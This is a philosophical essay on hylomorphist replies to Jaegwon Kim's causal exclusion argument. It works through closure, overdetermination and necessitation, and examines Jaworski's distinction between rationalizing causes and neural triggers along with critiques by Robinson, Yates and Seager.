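# Hylomorphic responses to the causal exclusion argument

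## The exclusion argument and what hylomorphists add to the debate

The causal exclusion argument in the philosophy of mind concerns whether thoughts, desires and sensations make anything happen. Its best-known form comes from Jaegwon Kim, who worked on it from the late 1980s up to his book *Physicalism, or Something Near Enough* (2005). Kim argues that if every physical effect already has a sufficient physical cause, then mental properties distinct from the physical ones have nothing left to cause. Hylomorphism, which goes back to Aristotle, is the doctrine that some or all complex things are composites of matter and form. Several present-day hylomorphists think it offers a way to resist Kim's argument, because the form of a living body makes a difference to what happens in it. Whether they are right depends on which of Kim's premises they can reasonably reject.

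### Kim's argument in two stages

Suppose that a woman is thirsty, forms the intention to reach for a glass, and reaches. Most people would say that her thirst brought about the intention and the intention brought about the movement of her arm. Kim's argument is a reductio. It grants a claim of this sort and derives a contradiction from it. The version below simplifies Marras and Yli-Vakkuri's reconstruction of the 2005 argument, in *The "Supervenience Argument"*, and applies it to the thirsty woman. Throughout, "her thirst" means an event, her being thirsty at a particular time, and "cause" means sufficient cause.

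Stage one:

1. Her thirst causes her intention to reach for the glass. (*Efficacy*, granted for the sake of argument.)
2. Her intention has a physical base, a state of her brain that guarantees the intention. (*Supervenience*.)
3. So her thirst causes the intention by causing that brain state.

Stage two:

4. That brain state has a sufficient physical cause, which occurs at the same time as the thirst. (*Causal closure*.)
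5. Her thirst is not identical with this physical cause. (*Distinctness*.)
6. No event has two sufficient causes at the same time, except in genuine cases of overdetermination. (*Exclusion*.)
7. The thirst and the physical cause do not overdetermine the brain state. (*Denial of overdetermination*.)
8. So her thirst does not cause the brain state.

Line 8 contradicts line 3, so the claim granted in line 1 must be rejected. If the effect is the movement of her arm, which is already physical, the argument needs only stage two.

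The step from 2 to 3 is less obvious than the rest. Supervenience means that there can be no mental difference without a physical one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and the Causal Exclusion Problem* gives the example of a Mona Lisa printed on a dot-matrix printer. The dots fix the picture, so giving her a frown would require moving dots. Kim reasons similarly about the intention, asking whether it occurs because the thirst caused it or because its base in the brain occurred, since given the base, the intention would have been there whatever had happened before. Neil Campbell traces the tension between these answers to what Kim calls Edwards's dictum, the principle that if something at a given moment already suffices for a thing's existence at that moment, no earlier cause contributes to it. Kim removes the tension by concluding that the thirst produces the intention by producing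 its base. Marras and Yli-Vakkuri do not see why the two answers should compete, though they do not contest the step.

Marras and Yli-Vakkuri also point out that Kim completes stage two in two ways. One uses closure, as above. The other gets the rival physical cause from the thirst's own base. This earlier brain state suffices for the thirst, and the thirst causes the later brain state, so the earlier brain state causes the later one as well. This second version does not use closure, so a hylomorphist who denies closure must also deny either that the thirst supervenes on the state of the woman's physical parts or that whatever suffices for a cause is itself a cause of the same effect.

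### Why anyone accepts efficacy and distinctness

Efficacy seems obvious, but there are also arguments for it. Donald Davidson distinguished having a reason from acting for that reason. The woman could be thirsty and yet reach for the glass only to get it off her papers. If she instead reaches *because* she is thirsty, the natural explanation of the difference is that her thirst helped cause her to reach. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Frank Jackson with an evolutionary argument. Organisms tend to inherit traits that improve their fitness, and thirst would not have improved an animal's fitness if it never caused the animal to move towards water.

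Mental properties are usually held to be distinct from physical ones because they are multiply realisable. A shark and a human being can both be hungry for fish although quite different neural activity underlies the hunger in each, so being hungry cannot be the same property as having either kind of activity. Kim then needs a further assumption to get from distinct properties to distinct causes. He takes an event to be a thing's having a property at a time, so different properties make different events. Marras and Yli-Vakkuri think this assumption is the trouble with the whole argument. Davidson held that a single event can have both a mental and a physical property, which would leave only one candidate cause. Marras and Yli-Vakkuri suggest that Kim's assumption about events could by itself imply that nonreductive physicalism is false, and so beg the question.

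### The evidence for causal closure

Causal closure is the principle that every physical event that has a cause at a time has a sufficient physical cause at that time. Some writers call this the completeness of physics and reserve "closure" for the stronger claim that physical events have *only* physical causes. Kim avoided the stronger claim because it would have ruled out mind-body causation before the argument began. The principle does not require determinism, since if physics is indeterministic, it can be read as the claim that prior physical circumstances fix the chances of every physical event.

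A popular defence of causal closure appeals to conservation laws, but these laws do not entail closure if removing an obstacle to an event is a way of causing it. According to the defence, a mind without mass or charge has no energy to give, so it could not move an arm without creating energy from nothing. Leibniz used a similar argument against Descartes. In *Causation in Physics & in Physicalism*, Tiehen imagines a billiard ball rolling towards a pocket. A nonphysical substance is about to stop the ball, but a second nonphysical substance blocks the first. The ball goes in just as the physical laws predict, with no change in total energy. Yet it would not have gone in without the second substance, so if this sort of dependence is causation, that substance is a nonphysical cause of a physical event. Nobody believes in such substances, and some philosophers deny that removing an obstacle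 causes what follows.

David Papineau, the philosopher who has done most to defend the principle, does not claim that they do. His case, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Naturalism* (2007), is inductive and historical. The mechanical philosophers of the early seventeenth century recognised no action except impact between bits of matter, which left no room for an immaterial mind to move anything. Newtonian physics set no limit on the kinds of force there might be, and early Newtonians readily posited mental and vital forces alongside gravity and magnetism. The conservation of energy, which physicists accepted around the middle of the nineteenth century, still allowed these special forces but required them to obey strict laws, because a force that arose spontaneously could have led to increases in energy. Special forces were finally rejected in the twentieth century, after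 physiologists studied the workings of the body in detail, especially nerve cells, and found no physical effects that they could not attribute to basic forces that also operate outside living things.

Physicists recognise a few fundamental forces, and nothing that happens in nerves or muscles has required them to add another. In the thirsty woman's case, motor neurons release neurotransmitters where they meet the muscle, the muscle fibres contract, and her arm extends. Nobody has found a step in this process that requires an additional force exerted by her thirst.

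This is good evidence against a special mental force. It is less clear how far it supports microphysical closure, the stronger principle that the smallest physical constituents and their laws fully determine every physical effect. Physiologists explain a nerve impulse in terms of membranes, ion channels and differences in concentration, without calculating it from the particles up. Their success supports the claim that there are no new forces much more directly than it supports microphysical closure, though the two are easy to confuse. Tiehen's separate worry is that many philosophers of physics no longer think there is any causation in fundamental physics. If they are right, someone arguing by induction to a conclusion about physical causes cannot simply read those causes off the basic equations.

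### Exclusion, overdetermination and necessitation

In ordinary overdetermination, two separate processes cause the same effect, and each would have caused it without the other. For example, someone drops a lit match in the rubbish just as lightning strikes the roof, and either would have burned the house down. Kim argues that the thirst and the brain state do not overdetermine the woman's reach in this way, because the thirst supervenes on the brain state and so the two are not separate. It would also be very odd if every action anyone performed for a reason were a coincidence of this kind.

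But this reply creates a problem for Kim. As Marras and Yli-Vakkuri remark, the exclusion premise sounds almost like a tautology: an event has at most one sufficient cause unless it has more than one. It has content only if overdetermination requires *independent* causes. The premise then rules out an effect's having two sufficient causes that depend on each other, and it is unclear why anyone should accept that. In the case of the lightning and the match, a second cause looks superfluous because each could have occurred alone, which is not true of dependent causes. Many nonreductive physicalists therefore accept what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls weak overdetermination, in which an effect has both a physical cause and a mental cause that could not have been absent given the physical one, and say that it is harmless.

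In *The Exclusion Problem*, Kroedel tests for overdetermination by asking whether the effect would still have occurred if either cause had occurred without the other. In a firing squad of two, the victim would still have died if only one soldier had fired, so the death is overdetermined. Suppose instead that a headache and the neural state underlying it both cause a hand to move towards an aspirin. If the headache had occurred without that neural state, some other state would have had to underlie it, and the rewiring this requires might well have cut the connection to the hand. The hand might then not have moved, so the headache and the neural state can both be causes without overdetermining the movement. The same reasoning applies to the thirst and the glass. But Kroedel relies on an account of causes as things that make a difference, and he grants that the problem is more severe when stated,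 as Kim does, in terms of sufficient causes.

*Dualism and Exclusion*, by Vaassen, discusses a more everyday example from Christian List and Daniel Stoljar. At a certain university, a committee of the most successful professors always decides on tenure. The professors vote no, which makes it the case that the university has decided no, and the candidate loses her job. Surely both the professors' decision and the university's caused her to lose it. The two decisions are distinct, since at another university the same professors could have voted the same way without settling the matter. Vaassen agrees that distinct causes can sometimes share an effect, but he denies that this rescues every view of the mind. Removing the university's decision while keeping the professors' vote would require changing how the university works, which would have widespread consequences. But if only a law of nature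 connects thirst to the brain, as many dualists believe, one small local exception to that law would remove the thirst and leave the brain state and the arm exactly as they were. Whether two distinct causes can share an effect therefore seems to depend on how closely they are connected.

The hylomorphic answers rely on a distinction between two notions of dependence, *necessitation* and *grounding*. Some facts necessitate others if the first could not obtain without the others. This may be because of the laws of nature, which rule out a perpetual motion machine, or because of something stricter, as with a square circle, which is impossible whatever the laws. Grounding is the relation in which one fact or thing obtains in virtue of another. For example, a tile's being scarlet grounds its being red, and so explains it. Necessitation need not explain anything. The woman's thirst necessitates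 that two and two make four, since that could not fail to be so, but does not explain it. On the standard account, grounding also runs only one way, so if the parts ground the whole, the whole does not ground the parts.

### Why nonreductive physicalists were the target

Nonreductive physicalism is the view that everything mental depends on the physical, but mental properties are not identical with physical ones. Most philosophers of mind have held it for decades, largely because of multiple realisation. Kim directed his argument at this view because its defenders already accept nearly all of his premises. They accept supervenience and causal closure as physicalists, and distinctness as opponents of reduction, and hardly any of them deny that mental states such as thirst cause behaviour. Other views reject one of these premises. Cartesian dualists reject closure, identity theorists reject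 distinctness, and epiphenomenalists reject efficacy. Nonreductive physicalists can only dispute exclusion or the denial of overdetermination, which is why so much of the literature is about those two premises.

Kim drew a reductionist conclusion from the argument. In a review of Kim's 2005 book, Gene Witmer summarises this conclusion as the view that mental properties, except for the intrinsic features of conscious experience, reduce to physical ones by way of their functions. A well-known worry is that the argument proves too much. The reasoning doesn't depend on the cause being mental, so if it rules out thirst as a cause, it may also rule out digestion, erosion and everything else that biologists and geologists study. Hylomorphists have a particular interest in this worry because they typically care about organisms first and minds only as part of what some organisms have.

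### Matter, form and the two kinds of hylomorphist

The *form* of a thing is what makes some matter a thing of a certain kind. Aristotle used the idea to distinguish a *substance*, which has a unity and powers of its own, from a heap or a mere arrangement. Austin (2020), in *Contemporary Hylomorphisms*, illustrates the difference with a house and a turtle. The materials in a timber yard could be a house without yet being one, but on his reading of Aristotle, no collection of parts could be a turtle without already being one, since only parts already engaged in a turtle's life have the capacity for it. Aristotle similarly said that a severed hand is a hand in name only, because what makes something a hand is what it can do, and it can do that only in a living body.

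A *causal power* is a thing's capacity to bring about a certain kind of effect, such as an electric charge's capacity to exert a force on other charges. Hylomorphists bring to the exclusion debate the idea that if the living body determines what a hand can do, then the body partly determines the causal powers of its parts. They disagree about how significant this idea is.

Kathrin Koslicki identifies form with structure. On her view, the parts of a water molecule are two hydrogen atoms, an oxygen atom, and the structure in which they are bonded. Chairs and statues therefore have forms, just as people do. Austin objects that structure is too easy to find. One can specify an arrangement for the front half of a trout and the back half of a turkey, but nobody thinks the two halves form a genuine unity. Koslicki replies that we should first determine which things exist, on independent scientific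 or commonsense grounds, and then look for their forms.

Robert Koons calls views that reduce form to the arrangement of parts "faint-hearted" and views like his own "staunch". Staunch hylomorphists hold that form is more than an arrangement and that only genuine substances have it, so a person has a form in this sense but a chair does not. They disagree about what form is. Koons takes the form of a substance to be a simple cause of its complex structure. William Jaworski identifies form with structure, but he still counts as staunch because he thinks the spatial arrangement of a person's parts necessitates her structure without explaining it.

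Hylomorphists may seem to face Kim's problem too. Yates argues in *Hylomorphism, or Something Near Enough* that if the parts of the body ground its form, then the parts ultimately explain whatever the form does. If they do not ground it, and the form still makes a difference to what physically happens, causal closure is threatened. The faint-hearted hylomorphist therefore faces the same pressure as the nonreductive physicalist, and the staunch hylomorphist the same pressure as the dualist. Austin, following Howard Robinson, thinks the staunch hylomorphist has to show how a form could act without breaking closure. Appealing to form does not by itself answer the exclusion argument, because a hylomorphist still has to say which of its claims is false, or which one Kim's readers have misunderstood.

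Jaworski keeps causal closure but rejects exclusion, arguing that the thirst and the neural events are different kinds of cause, so a sufficient neural cause does not prevent the thirst from being a cause too. Koons rejects closure because he thinks that the powers of a person's parts derive at least partly from the whole person. Yates accepts a strong form of closure but reinterprets it, so that physics supplies all the powers while the geometric structure of the whole determines how some of them take effect. David Charles, following Aristotle, rejects the distinctness premise. He denies that the woman's thirst divides into purely mental and purely physical components that could compete as causes.

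## Reasons and neural events as different kinds of cause

William Jaworski is among the philosophers who treat reasons and neural mechanisms as different kinds of cause. He adds a theory of structure to explain why there are two kinds of cause when the thirsty woman reaches for her glass.

### Structure as a power to configure materials

Jaworski introduces structure with a thought experiment, which Seager (2016) quotes in a review of Jaworski's book *Structure and the Metaphysics of Mind*. Someone puts a man called Godehard into a very strong bag and squashes him with several tons of force. Nothing leaks out, so the bag contains the same materials as before, but it no longer contains a human being who can think, feel and act. Jaworski thinks the materials have lost their structure. He takes structure to be a basic feature of the world that partly explains what things are and what they can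 do, and that also explains how a living thing remains the same individual while matter and energy pass through it.

In *Hylomorphism and the Metaphysics of Structure* (2014), Jaworski describes structures as powers to configure the materials that compose individuals. The thirsty woman, for example, has the power to configure the materials that compose her body. Most powers can go unexercised. A glass can be fragile for years without breaking, because it breaks only when it meets something with a matching power to break it. Jaworski explains in a blog post, *Hylomorphism and Mind-Body Problems*, that structure needs no matching power, so an individual that has a structure is always exercising it. If the woman stopped configuring her materials, she would cease to exist. Jaworski also takes structures to be *tropes*, properties that each belong to one particular thing. The woman and her sister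 therefore have two separate structures, even if the structures are exactly alike.

For Jaworski, explanation stops at structure. We can ask how certain materials came to be part of Socrates, and the answer may be that Socrates ate them, but we can't ask how his structure makes those materials into one thing, because that is simply what structured individuals do. In *Hylomorphism, or Something Near Enough*, Yates detects "an air of circularity" here. A woman's parts compose a human being because her nature is to configure materials in that way, not because of how the parts are arranged. Yet she has that nature only because she has the structure.

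Structure gives the woman powers that her materials lack by themselves, such as the powers to think and perceive. Jaworski calls these powers emergent, but he denies that they ever interfere with physical laws. An organism can use molecules only because they keep their own powers, just as a builder can use bricks in a wall only because bricks keep their shape under compression. Jaworski contrasts his view with that of Roger Sperry, an emergentist who held that higher-level powers override lower-level ones.

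It can be hard to tell whether a whole has emergent powers. In the comments on another of Jaworski's posts, *The Hylomorphic Mind (Part 2)*, Eric Thomson gave the example of two neurons that may oscillate when a synapse couples them, though neither would alone. Jaworski replied that two people can dance a tango, which neither could do alone, but it does not follow that they compose a third individual. He argued that the pair of neurons would be an individual only if it had powers that the operation of the two neurons could not explain. He suspected it had none, but called this an "untutored empirical conjecture". Thomson had tried to design the example to favour a new individual, and he could not see what further observation would settle the question. Jaworski conceded that such cases will stay unclear until we know the conditions under which emergent powers appear.

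Seager's related worry is that physicalists can accept most of the story about Godehard. They also think that squashing a man rearranges his particles, and none of them believes that the properties of particles settle everything regardless of their arrangement. One might predict from the properties of quarks and electrons that titanium is a possible element, but whether any titanium exists depends on how those particles are arranged. Seager also imagines a triangle of three steel rods joined by tight springs. It has a structure and preserves itself against outside forces within limits, but it is very doubtful that it has the unity of an organism. Jaworski therefore has to say that the structure of a living thing explains what no description of its parts and their relations could. He accepts that this is an empirical claim, and writes that hylomorphism would turn out to be false if physics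 could one day describe biological and psychological structures exhaustively.

Actions have structures too. When the woman reaches for the glass, she imposes an order on how her nerves and muscles exercise their powers. The glass also plays a part, by resisting her fingers as they close around it. Her reach is an event composed of these smaller activities, and Jaworski takes thinking, feeling and perceiving to be coordinated activities of the same general sort. In the comments on one post, he gives the example of Gabriel, who goes to the shop because he wants enough wine for a party. When we mention Gabriel's wanting the wine, we are describing how the activities of his parts fit together, not a separate event that sets his legs in motion.

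### Five claims that cannot all be true

In *Hylomorphism and the Problem of Mental Causation (Part 1)*, a blog post from 2016, Jaworski states the problem as a set of five claims:

1. Actions have mental causes.
2. Actions have physical causes.
3. The mental causes are distinct from the physical ones.
4. An action that has more than one cause is overdetermined.
5. Actions are not overdetermined.

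The first three claims imply that actions have more than one cause, and the last two imply that they do not. At least one claim must therefore be false, though there is some reason to accept each.

Jaworski keeps claim 1 because he thinks people really do act on their thoughts and feelings. He keeps claim 2 because an action consists of activities of the body's parts, which have to retain their physical powers if they are to take part in it. His reason for claim 3 comes from the squashed man. Some properties, such as mass, belong to the materials whether or not anything structures them. Thinking and feeling do not survive the squashing, so they must be different properties. (A physicalist could object that shape doesn't survive the squashing either, and that shape is a physical property.)

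That leaves claim 4, the counterpart of Kim's exclusion premise. As one reader of the post complained, it looks false as it stands, since almost everything that happens has several causes. Jaworski answered that philosophers accept it because they assume that the causes of an action are independent and that each is sufficient by itself. But he thinks this reasoning applies only to causes of the same type. He says that high blood alcohol and faulty brakes both contribute to car crashes, but nobody thinks they overdetermine the crashes, because they contribute in different ways.

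This analogy is weaker than Jaworski needs. Drink and bad brakes do not overdetermine a crash because neither is enough for it. A sober driver might have steered the car onto the verge, and a drunk one might have stopped in time with good brakes. The difference in how they contribute seems irrelevant. Two people pushing a stalled car up a hill contribute in the same way, yet they do not overdetermine its movement if neither could have moved it alone. Kim's argument concerns a neural cause that is sufficient. Claim 2 says only that actions have physical causes, so a fair test of Jaworski's view has to add that those causes are sufficient.

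To show how the claims can be made consistent, Jaworski introduces two technical terms. Thoughts, feelings and perceptions *rationalize* actions, while neural events *trigger* the muscular subsystems that actions involve. He then rewrites the first three claims:

- 1′. Thoughts, feelings or perceptions rationalize actions.
- 2′. Events in the nervous system trigger muscular contractions.
- 3′. Rationalizing causes are distinct from physiological triggers.

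These are plainly consistent. Claim 4 drops out, and claim 5 becomes two claims, that an action has only one rationalizing cause and that it has only one physiological trigger. Jaworski can accept or deny either one. The woman might reach for the glass both because she is thirsty and because she does not want to offend the host who poured the water. She would then have two reasons for reaching, but that would leave open how many neural triggers there were.

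Jaworski thinks that Kim's diagrams have helped to hide this solution. Kim draws one arrow from the mental event to the effect and a similar one from the physical event. The matching arrows suggest that there is only one kind of causal relation, something like triggering. Jaworski would rather draw an action as a complex event to which physiological, psychological, social and environmental factors all make necessary contributions of different kinds.

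However, the rewriting also changes the effect, since claim 1′ is about actions and claim 2′ is about muscular contractions. Kim could ask whether the woman's thirst contributed to the contractions of the muscles in her arm. If it did not, then her thirst explains her reach without contributing to any of the bodily movements that make up the reach. If it did, then one effect again has both a sufficient neural cause and a mental cause. Jaworski's most natural answer is that her thirst explains why the contractions are coordinated as a reach. But the order in which muscles contract is itself physical, and it depends on the order in which neurons fire.

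Skrzypek, in *Three Concerns for Structural Hylomorphism*, raises another overdetermination problem for hylomorphists who identify form with structure. He argues that they recognise a great many overlapping but distinct objects, and that this commits them to systematic overdetermination. Jaworski, one of his targets, is less exposed than the others may be, because he denies that there are any bricks, tables or planets. He thinks that mere aggregates have no powers beyond those of their elementary parts. If there is no brick, the brick and its atoms cannot both break the window.

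### Necessitation without explanation

Jaworski reintroduces sufficiency when he answers his critics in *Hylomorphism and the Problem of Mental Causation (Part 2)*. The critics argue that if hylomorphism is true, lower-level physical conditions necessitate everything a person intentionally does. If those conditions necessitate her actions, they also explain them, and if they explain her actions, her thoughts and feelings do not. They conclude that if hylomorphism is true, a person's thoughts and feelings do not explain her actions.

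He accepts that physical conditions necessitate actions. He believes that all our capacities are essentially embodied, so a perfect physical replica of the thirsty woman would also have her structure and would do the same things in the same surroundings. On this view, a "structure zombie", a physical duplicate of a person that lacked the person's structure, is impossible.

Jaworski denies that whatever necessitates an action thereby explains it. Physical properties are defined as necessitating mental ones if, whenever anything has a mental property F, it also has some physical property G, and nothing could have G without having F. This definition does not include the word "because". Jaworski adds that Kim himself helped establish this point in the 1980s.

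He supports it by listing very different theories that all imply the same necessitation. Suppose that God has decreed that mental and physical properties go together in every possible world. Physical properties then necessitate mental ones, but God's decree explains the connection. Or suppose that mental properties are impossible. The definition is then trivially satisfied, because no mental property ever lacks a physical partner. Nothing explains why people have mental properties, since nobody has any.

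He grants that a description of the neural events explains *how* the woman was able to reach, since it describes the subsystems that she coordinated. Her thirst explains *why* she coordinated them in that way on that occasion. The first explanation does not displace the second, so the critics' conclusion does not follow.

Jaworski is right about the definition, but the theories he lists as compatible with necessitation include epiphenomenalism, the view that mental states have physical causes but no effects. So the fact that necessitation is not explanation removes an argument against mental causes but leaves open whether thirst has any effects.

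The definition also concerns properties that a thing has at the same time, whereas Kim's closure premise concerns the causes of physical events. On Yates's reading, Jaworski grants that earlier lower-level events are sufficient to cause the later ones on which behaviour depends, without the powers that structure brings. Everyone in the debate, including Jaworski, agrees that an earlier neural event of this kind causes the later one and doesn't just necessitate it. Distinguishing necessitation from explanation doesn't remove this cause, so Jaworski's answer to Kim has to rest on the claim that there are two kinds of causation.

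Seager doubts that reasons and neural events are different kinds of cause. He notes that Jaworski accepts that the physical state of the world necessitates all structure but denies that it *determines* all structure. As far as Seager can see, the only difference is whether the physical state also explains the structure. A physicalist could reasonably identify structured individuals with the physical states that necessitate them, and treat reasons as "a cognitive explanatory gloss" on physical processes that do all the causing. Seager admits that this is risky for the physicalist, because if there can be brute necessary connections, as Jaworski allows, physical stuff might necessitate something that is not physical.

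The word "rationalize" cannot settle the question either. If the thirsty woman picks up the glass only to get it off her papers, as in Davidson's sort of case, her thirst still makes reaching for it reasonable. If that were all Jaworski meant by rationalizing, her thirst would rationalize an action that she did not do because of it. He must mean that she acted *because* she was thirsty. He might say that she imposes a different structure on her activities when she reaches in order to drink. This seems plausible, as she will go on to bring the glass to her lips. But on his own view the two cases also differ physically, and that difference is enough to cause the difference in what her arm does next. A philosopher who asked whether thirst moves anything will therefore still want to know what the structure contributes.

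### Robinson's argument from closure

Howard Robinson presses this question hardest, in papers from 2014 and 2021. He argues that modern hylomorphists want structure to have real effects while accepting that the world is closed under physics, and that they cannot have both. Pinheiro da Silva (2023), in *A Hole Without the Whole*, reports that Robinson starts from three positions on structure:

- Structures figure in the explanations that biologists and other special scientists give, but the world is closed under physics.
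- Closure fails because new laws emerge in complex wholes, though these laws do not involve purposes.
- Closure fails because new laws emerge that do involve purposes, as the laws of biology or psychology might.

Robinson thinks that structure has real efficacy only if the emergent laws involve purposes, because otherwise the organised whole has no end of its own. If the laws do not involve purposes, one could say that atoms simply have the property of reacting differently to one another when grouped in certain ways. In his view, hylomorphists want the efficacy that comes with emergent laws but are unwilling to give up closure.

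Robinson never defines closure. Pinheiro da Silva (2026), in *Hylomorphism and the Causal Closure of the Physical*, therefore works out from scattered passages what he takes it to require:

- All forces operate at the bottom level.
- There is a complete bottom-up explanation of where the physical parts of things end up, in terms of the most basic constituents and the laws that govern them.
- Basic physics applies to these constituents inside complex structures just as it does when they are more isolated.

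Together these amount to microphysical closure. They are much stronger than Kim's closure premise, which leaves open that the sufficient physical cause might be a higher-level state. Pinheiro da Silva then sets out the argument in numbered steps, which run in substance as follows:

- P1. If the world is closed under physics, all forces operate at the fundamental physical level.
- P2. These fundamental forces give a complete causal explanation of how matter is distributed.
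- P3. So, given closure, no additional structural forces help to determine where matter is or how it moves. (From P1 and P2.)
- P4. A structure has causal efficacy only if it exerts forces that make a difference to the distribution of matter, over and above the difference that fundamental forces make.
- P5. So, given closure, higher-level structures have no causal efficacy. (From P3 and P4.)
- P6. Only what has causal efficacy is part of concrete physical reality. (This is the *Eleatic Principle*, which goes back to Plato.)
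- P7. So, given closure, higher-level structures are not part of concrete physical reality, and are at most useful concepts. (From P5 and P6.)
- P8. A realist hylomorphist needs structures to be part of concrete physical reality.
- P9. Modern hylomorphists accept both realist hylomorphism and closure.
- C. So modern hylomorphism is incoherent. (From P7, P8 and P9.)

Jaworski can't avoid the problem by denying the Eleatic Principle, because he accepts it. According to Seager, he must intend a strong version, on which every real property can cause something. If being affected were enough to make a property real, epiphenomenal properties could be real too.

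He disputes the requirement in P4 that a structure must exert a force. On his view, the woman's thirst adds no force to those her muscles exert, and her structure coordinates the activity of parts that retain their ordinary powers. He would also ask what "complete" means in P2. If it means only that the fundamental forces and the initial conditions are sufficient for where matter ends up, he agrees. If it means that nothing else is a cause of what she does, Robinson has assumed what he needed to prove.

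Pinheiro da Silva rejects P4 as well, but he doesn't think this is enough to save Jaworski's position. He also denies that microphysical forces settle every outcome, and he treats structure as a constraint on which physical possibility comes about. Jaworski cannot accept this while maintaining that lower-level conditions necessitate everything we do. Pinheiro da Silva considers three theses in Jaworski's book irreconcilable: a strict version of closure, the rejection of top-down causation, and the claim that organisms have irreducible causal powers. He says that needing to mention structure in our explanations does not give structure any causal power, since we may need to mention it only because we know too little about the microphysical details.

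Robinson has since challenged the idea that form and physical causes explain different things. In *Middle-sized Objects, Hylomorphism and Transubstantiation* (2025), he distinguishes two hypotheses. On the first, physical causes could in principle explain how matter moves and where it ends up, and form answers other kinds of "why" question. On the second, form is also needed to explain how matter moves. Robinson thinks Aristotle and Aquinas plainly held the second. On his reading, they accepted a mechanical explanation of how water rises from the earth and falls again as rain, but they needed form to explain how vertebrae come to exist, because the mechanical breaking of one long bone in the womb could not produce a spine.

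Robinson asks how a form can unify anything in a substantial sense if the parts would work together in the same way without it. His immediate target is David Oderberg, who thinks only philosophers, not biologists, could discover form, but the question applies equally to Jaworski. Jaworski could reply that the question describes an impossible situation. Since physical twins are always structural twins, the woman's parts could not work together as they do unless she had her structure. This is a fair point about the question's wording, but it doesn't help Jaworski much. An epiphenomenalist who held that brain states produce thirst with absolute necessity could also say that the neurons would never have fired that way without the thirst, even though she thinks the thirst has no effects.

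### Structure as a useful description

Robinson would let biologists keep talking about structure. In his 2014 paper, which Pinheiro da Silva quotes in his thesis, he admits the appeal of an argument for realism about it. The concept of structure is essential to most natural sciences, and we should be realists about whatever is essential to a valid way of understanding the world. But he also finds it appealing to think that the concept applies whenever certain elements stand in the right relations, and that we can specify those relations without mentioning structure. We need only say where each element is and how it affects the others.

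Robinson thinks that structure never contributes anything beyond the forces of physics, and that "structure" is a good word for describing matter that physics has already accounted for. Suppose we know where every sodium and chloride ion in a salt crystal is, and what forces each exerts on its neighbours. Being told that the ions form a cubic lattice would be useful, and would save us a long time working it out, but it would add nothing that was missing from the original description. Kim similarly distinguished genuine causation from explanations that merely use convenient concepts.

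Pinheiro da Silva points out in his thesis that Robinson passes over a middle position, weak emergentism. Weak emergentists hold that structures are real even though they depend entirely on their parts and reduce to them. A lattice, for example, can be real without being anything more than its parts. Pinheiro da Silva acknowledges that Robinson may have good reasons to think the position unstable. It is of little use to Jaworski, because he thinks that a person's structure does not reduce to anything.

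Robinson, however, is not a physicalist. In the abstract of a talk rejecting Jaworski's defence of hylomorphism, he proposes to develop a "radically dualist" option on which only basic physics and the mind are fundamental levels. He can therefore treat livers and oak trees as convenient ways of conceiving of matter, since there is a mind to do the conceiving. This treatment of structure is harder for a physicalist to adopt. If thinking is a structured activity of the brain, as Jaworski believes, then the concepts we use to describe structure also belong to something structured. The physicalist will have to say that these concepts reduce to physical states, which Jaworski denies.

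### The pigeon that pecks at red things

Yates objects that Jaworski's answer to Kim, even if it works, does not need hylomorphism. He compares it to Stephen Yablo's 1992 account of mental causation. Yablo imagines a pigeon called Sophie, trained to peck at red things, who sees a scarlet object and pecks at it. He asks whether she pecked because the object was red or because it was scarlet.

Red is a *determinable* property, and scarlet is one of its *determinates*, or more specific ways of being red. The object's being scarlet was sufficient for the peck, but Sophie would also have pecked if it had been crimson, so its being scarlet was more specific than the effect required. Its being coloured would have been too general, since she would not have pecked at something blue. Yablo says that a cause has to be *proportional* to its effect, meaning that no more general property would have been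 sufficient for the effect and no more specific property was necessary. By this test, Sophie pecked because the object was red.

The proportional cause depends on which effect we are explaining. If Sophie pecks slightly faster at scarlet things than at crimson ones, then the target's being scarlet is the proportional cause of her pecking in precisely the way she did. Philosophers call this a *dual explanandum* strategy because the two causes explain different effects.

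If a few of the woman's neurons had fired a millisecond later, she would still have been thirsty and would still have reached for her glass, though her hand might have taken a slightly different path. So her thirst is the proportional cause of her reaching, and the exact state of her brain is the proportional cause of the exact path of her hand. Jaworski draws a similar distinction between what rationalizes an action and what triggers muscle contractions.

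But redness is not emergent, since the object's being scarlet grounds its being red. If redness can still be a cause, then a higher-level property can be a cause even when lower-level properties ground it. A physicalist can therefore say everything about thirst that Jaworski says in reply to Kim, without positing basic structural powers. Yates concludes that structure "doesn't earn its ontological keep causally" on Jaworski's view. He allows that Jaworski may have other reasons to believe in structure, such as its role in making many parts into one thing.

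According to Seager, Jaworski denies that determinables are real properties. On his view, there are particular shades of red, but no additional property of redness. He could therefore resist the comparison by saying that the cause Yablo's physicalist has picked out does not exist, whereas the woman's structure and the powers it gives her do. This reply is dangerous for him because his reason for rejecting redness is an exclusion argument. He argues that whenever something's being red seems to cause an event, its exact shade is the entire cause. Kim's argument that the brain state alone causes what we attribute to thirst has the same form.

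Jaworski uses the exclusion argument against redness but rejects it in the case of thirst. He therefore has to say that red and scarlet would contribute to the peck in the same way, so that one of them is superfluous, but that thirst and neural events contribute to the reach in different ways. This is consistent, but it means that he cannot defend his two kinds of causation by pointing out how often we explain things by general features rather than specific ones. We often explain things by redness, and he thinks that we are not picking out a real cause when we do.

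### Jaworski's best replies

In *Hylomorphism, Explanatory Practice, and the Problem of Mental Causation* (2020), Jaworski approaches the problem through an exchange between Kim and Tyler Burge. Burge suggested that the problem would go away if philosophers took ordinary explanations more seriously, since we are far more confident that people act on their beliefs and desires than we are of any metaphysical premise that implies they can't. Kim replied that taking ordinary explanations seriously does not explain how mental causation works. Burge then hinted that mental and physical causation are different forms of causation that do not compete.

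Jaworski thinks that Burge was right but didn't adequately explain what different forms of causation are, how to tell them apart, or what keeps the mental and physical forms from competing. His answers all come from the distinction between structure and what has it. Neural events contribute to the woman's reach because they are among the things that she structures. Her thirst contributes because it is one of the ways in which her behaviour is structured. If these are different roles in one composite event, her thirst and the neural events cannot exclude each other, because there is no single role of "the cause of her reach" for which they compete.

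This replies directly to the charge that reasons are only a gloss. Seager and Robinson both suppose that even after we establish that an explanation is true and irreducible, we can still ask whether the thing it mentions is *really* a cause. Yates notes that Jaworski rejects this distinction between new causal explanations and new causes. If the woman reached because she was thirsty, and no description of her neurons could replace that explanation, then for Jaworski there is no further question whether her thirst was a cause. He can add that his critics are suspicious because they think of every cause as a trigger. He never claimed that thirst was a trigger, and it would be a poor one.

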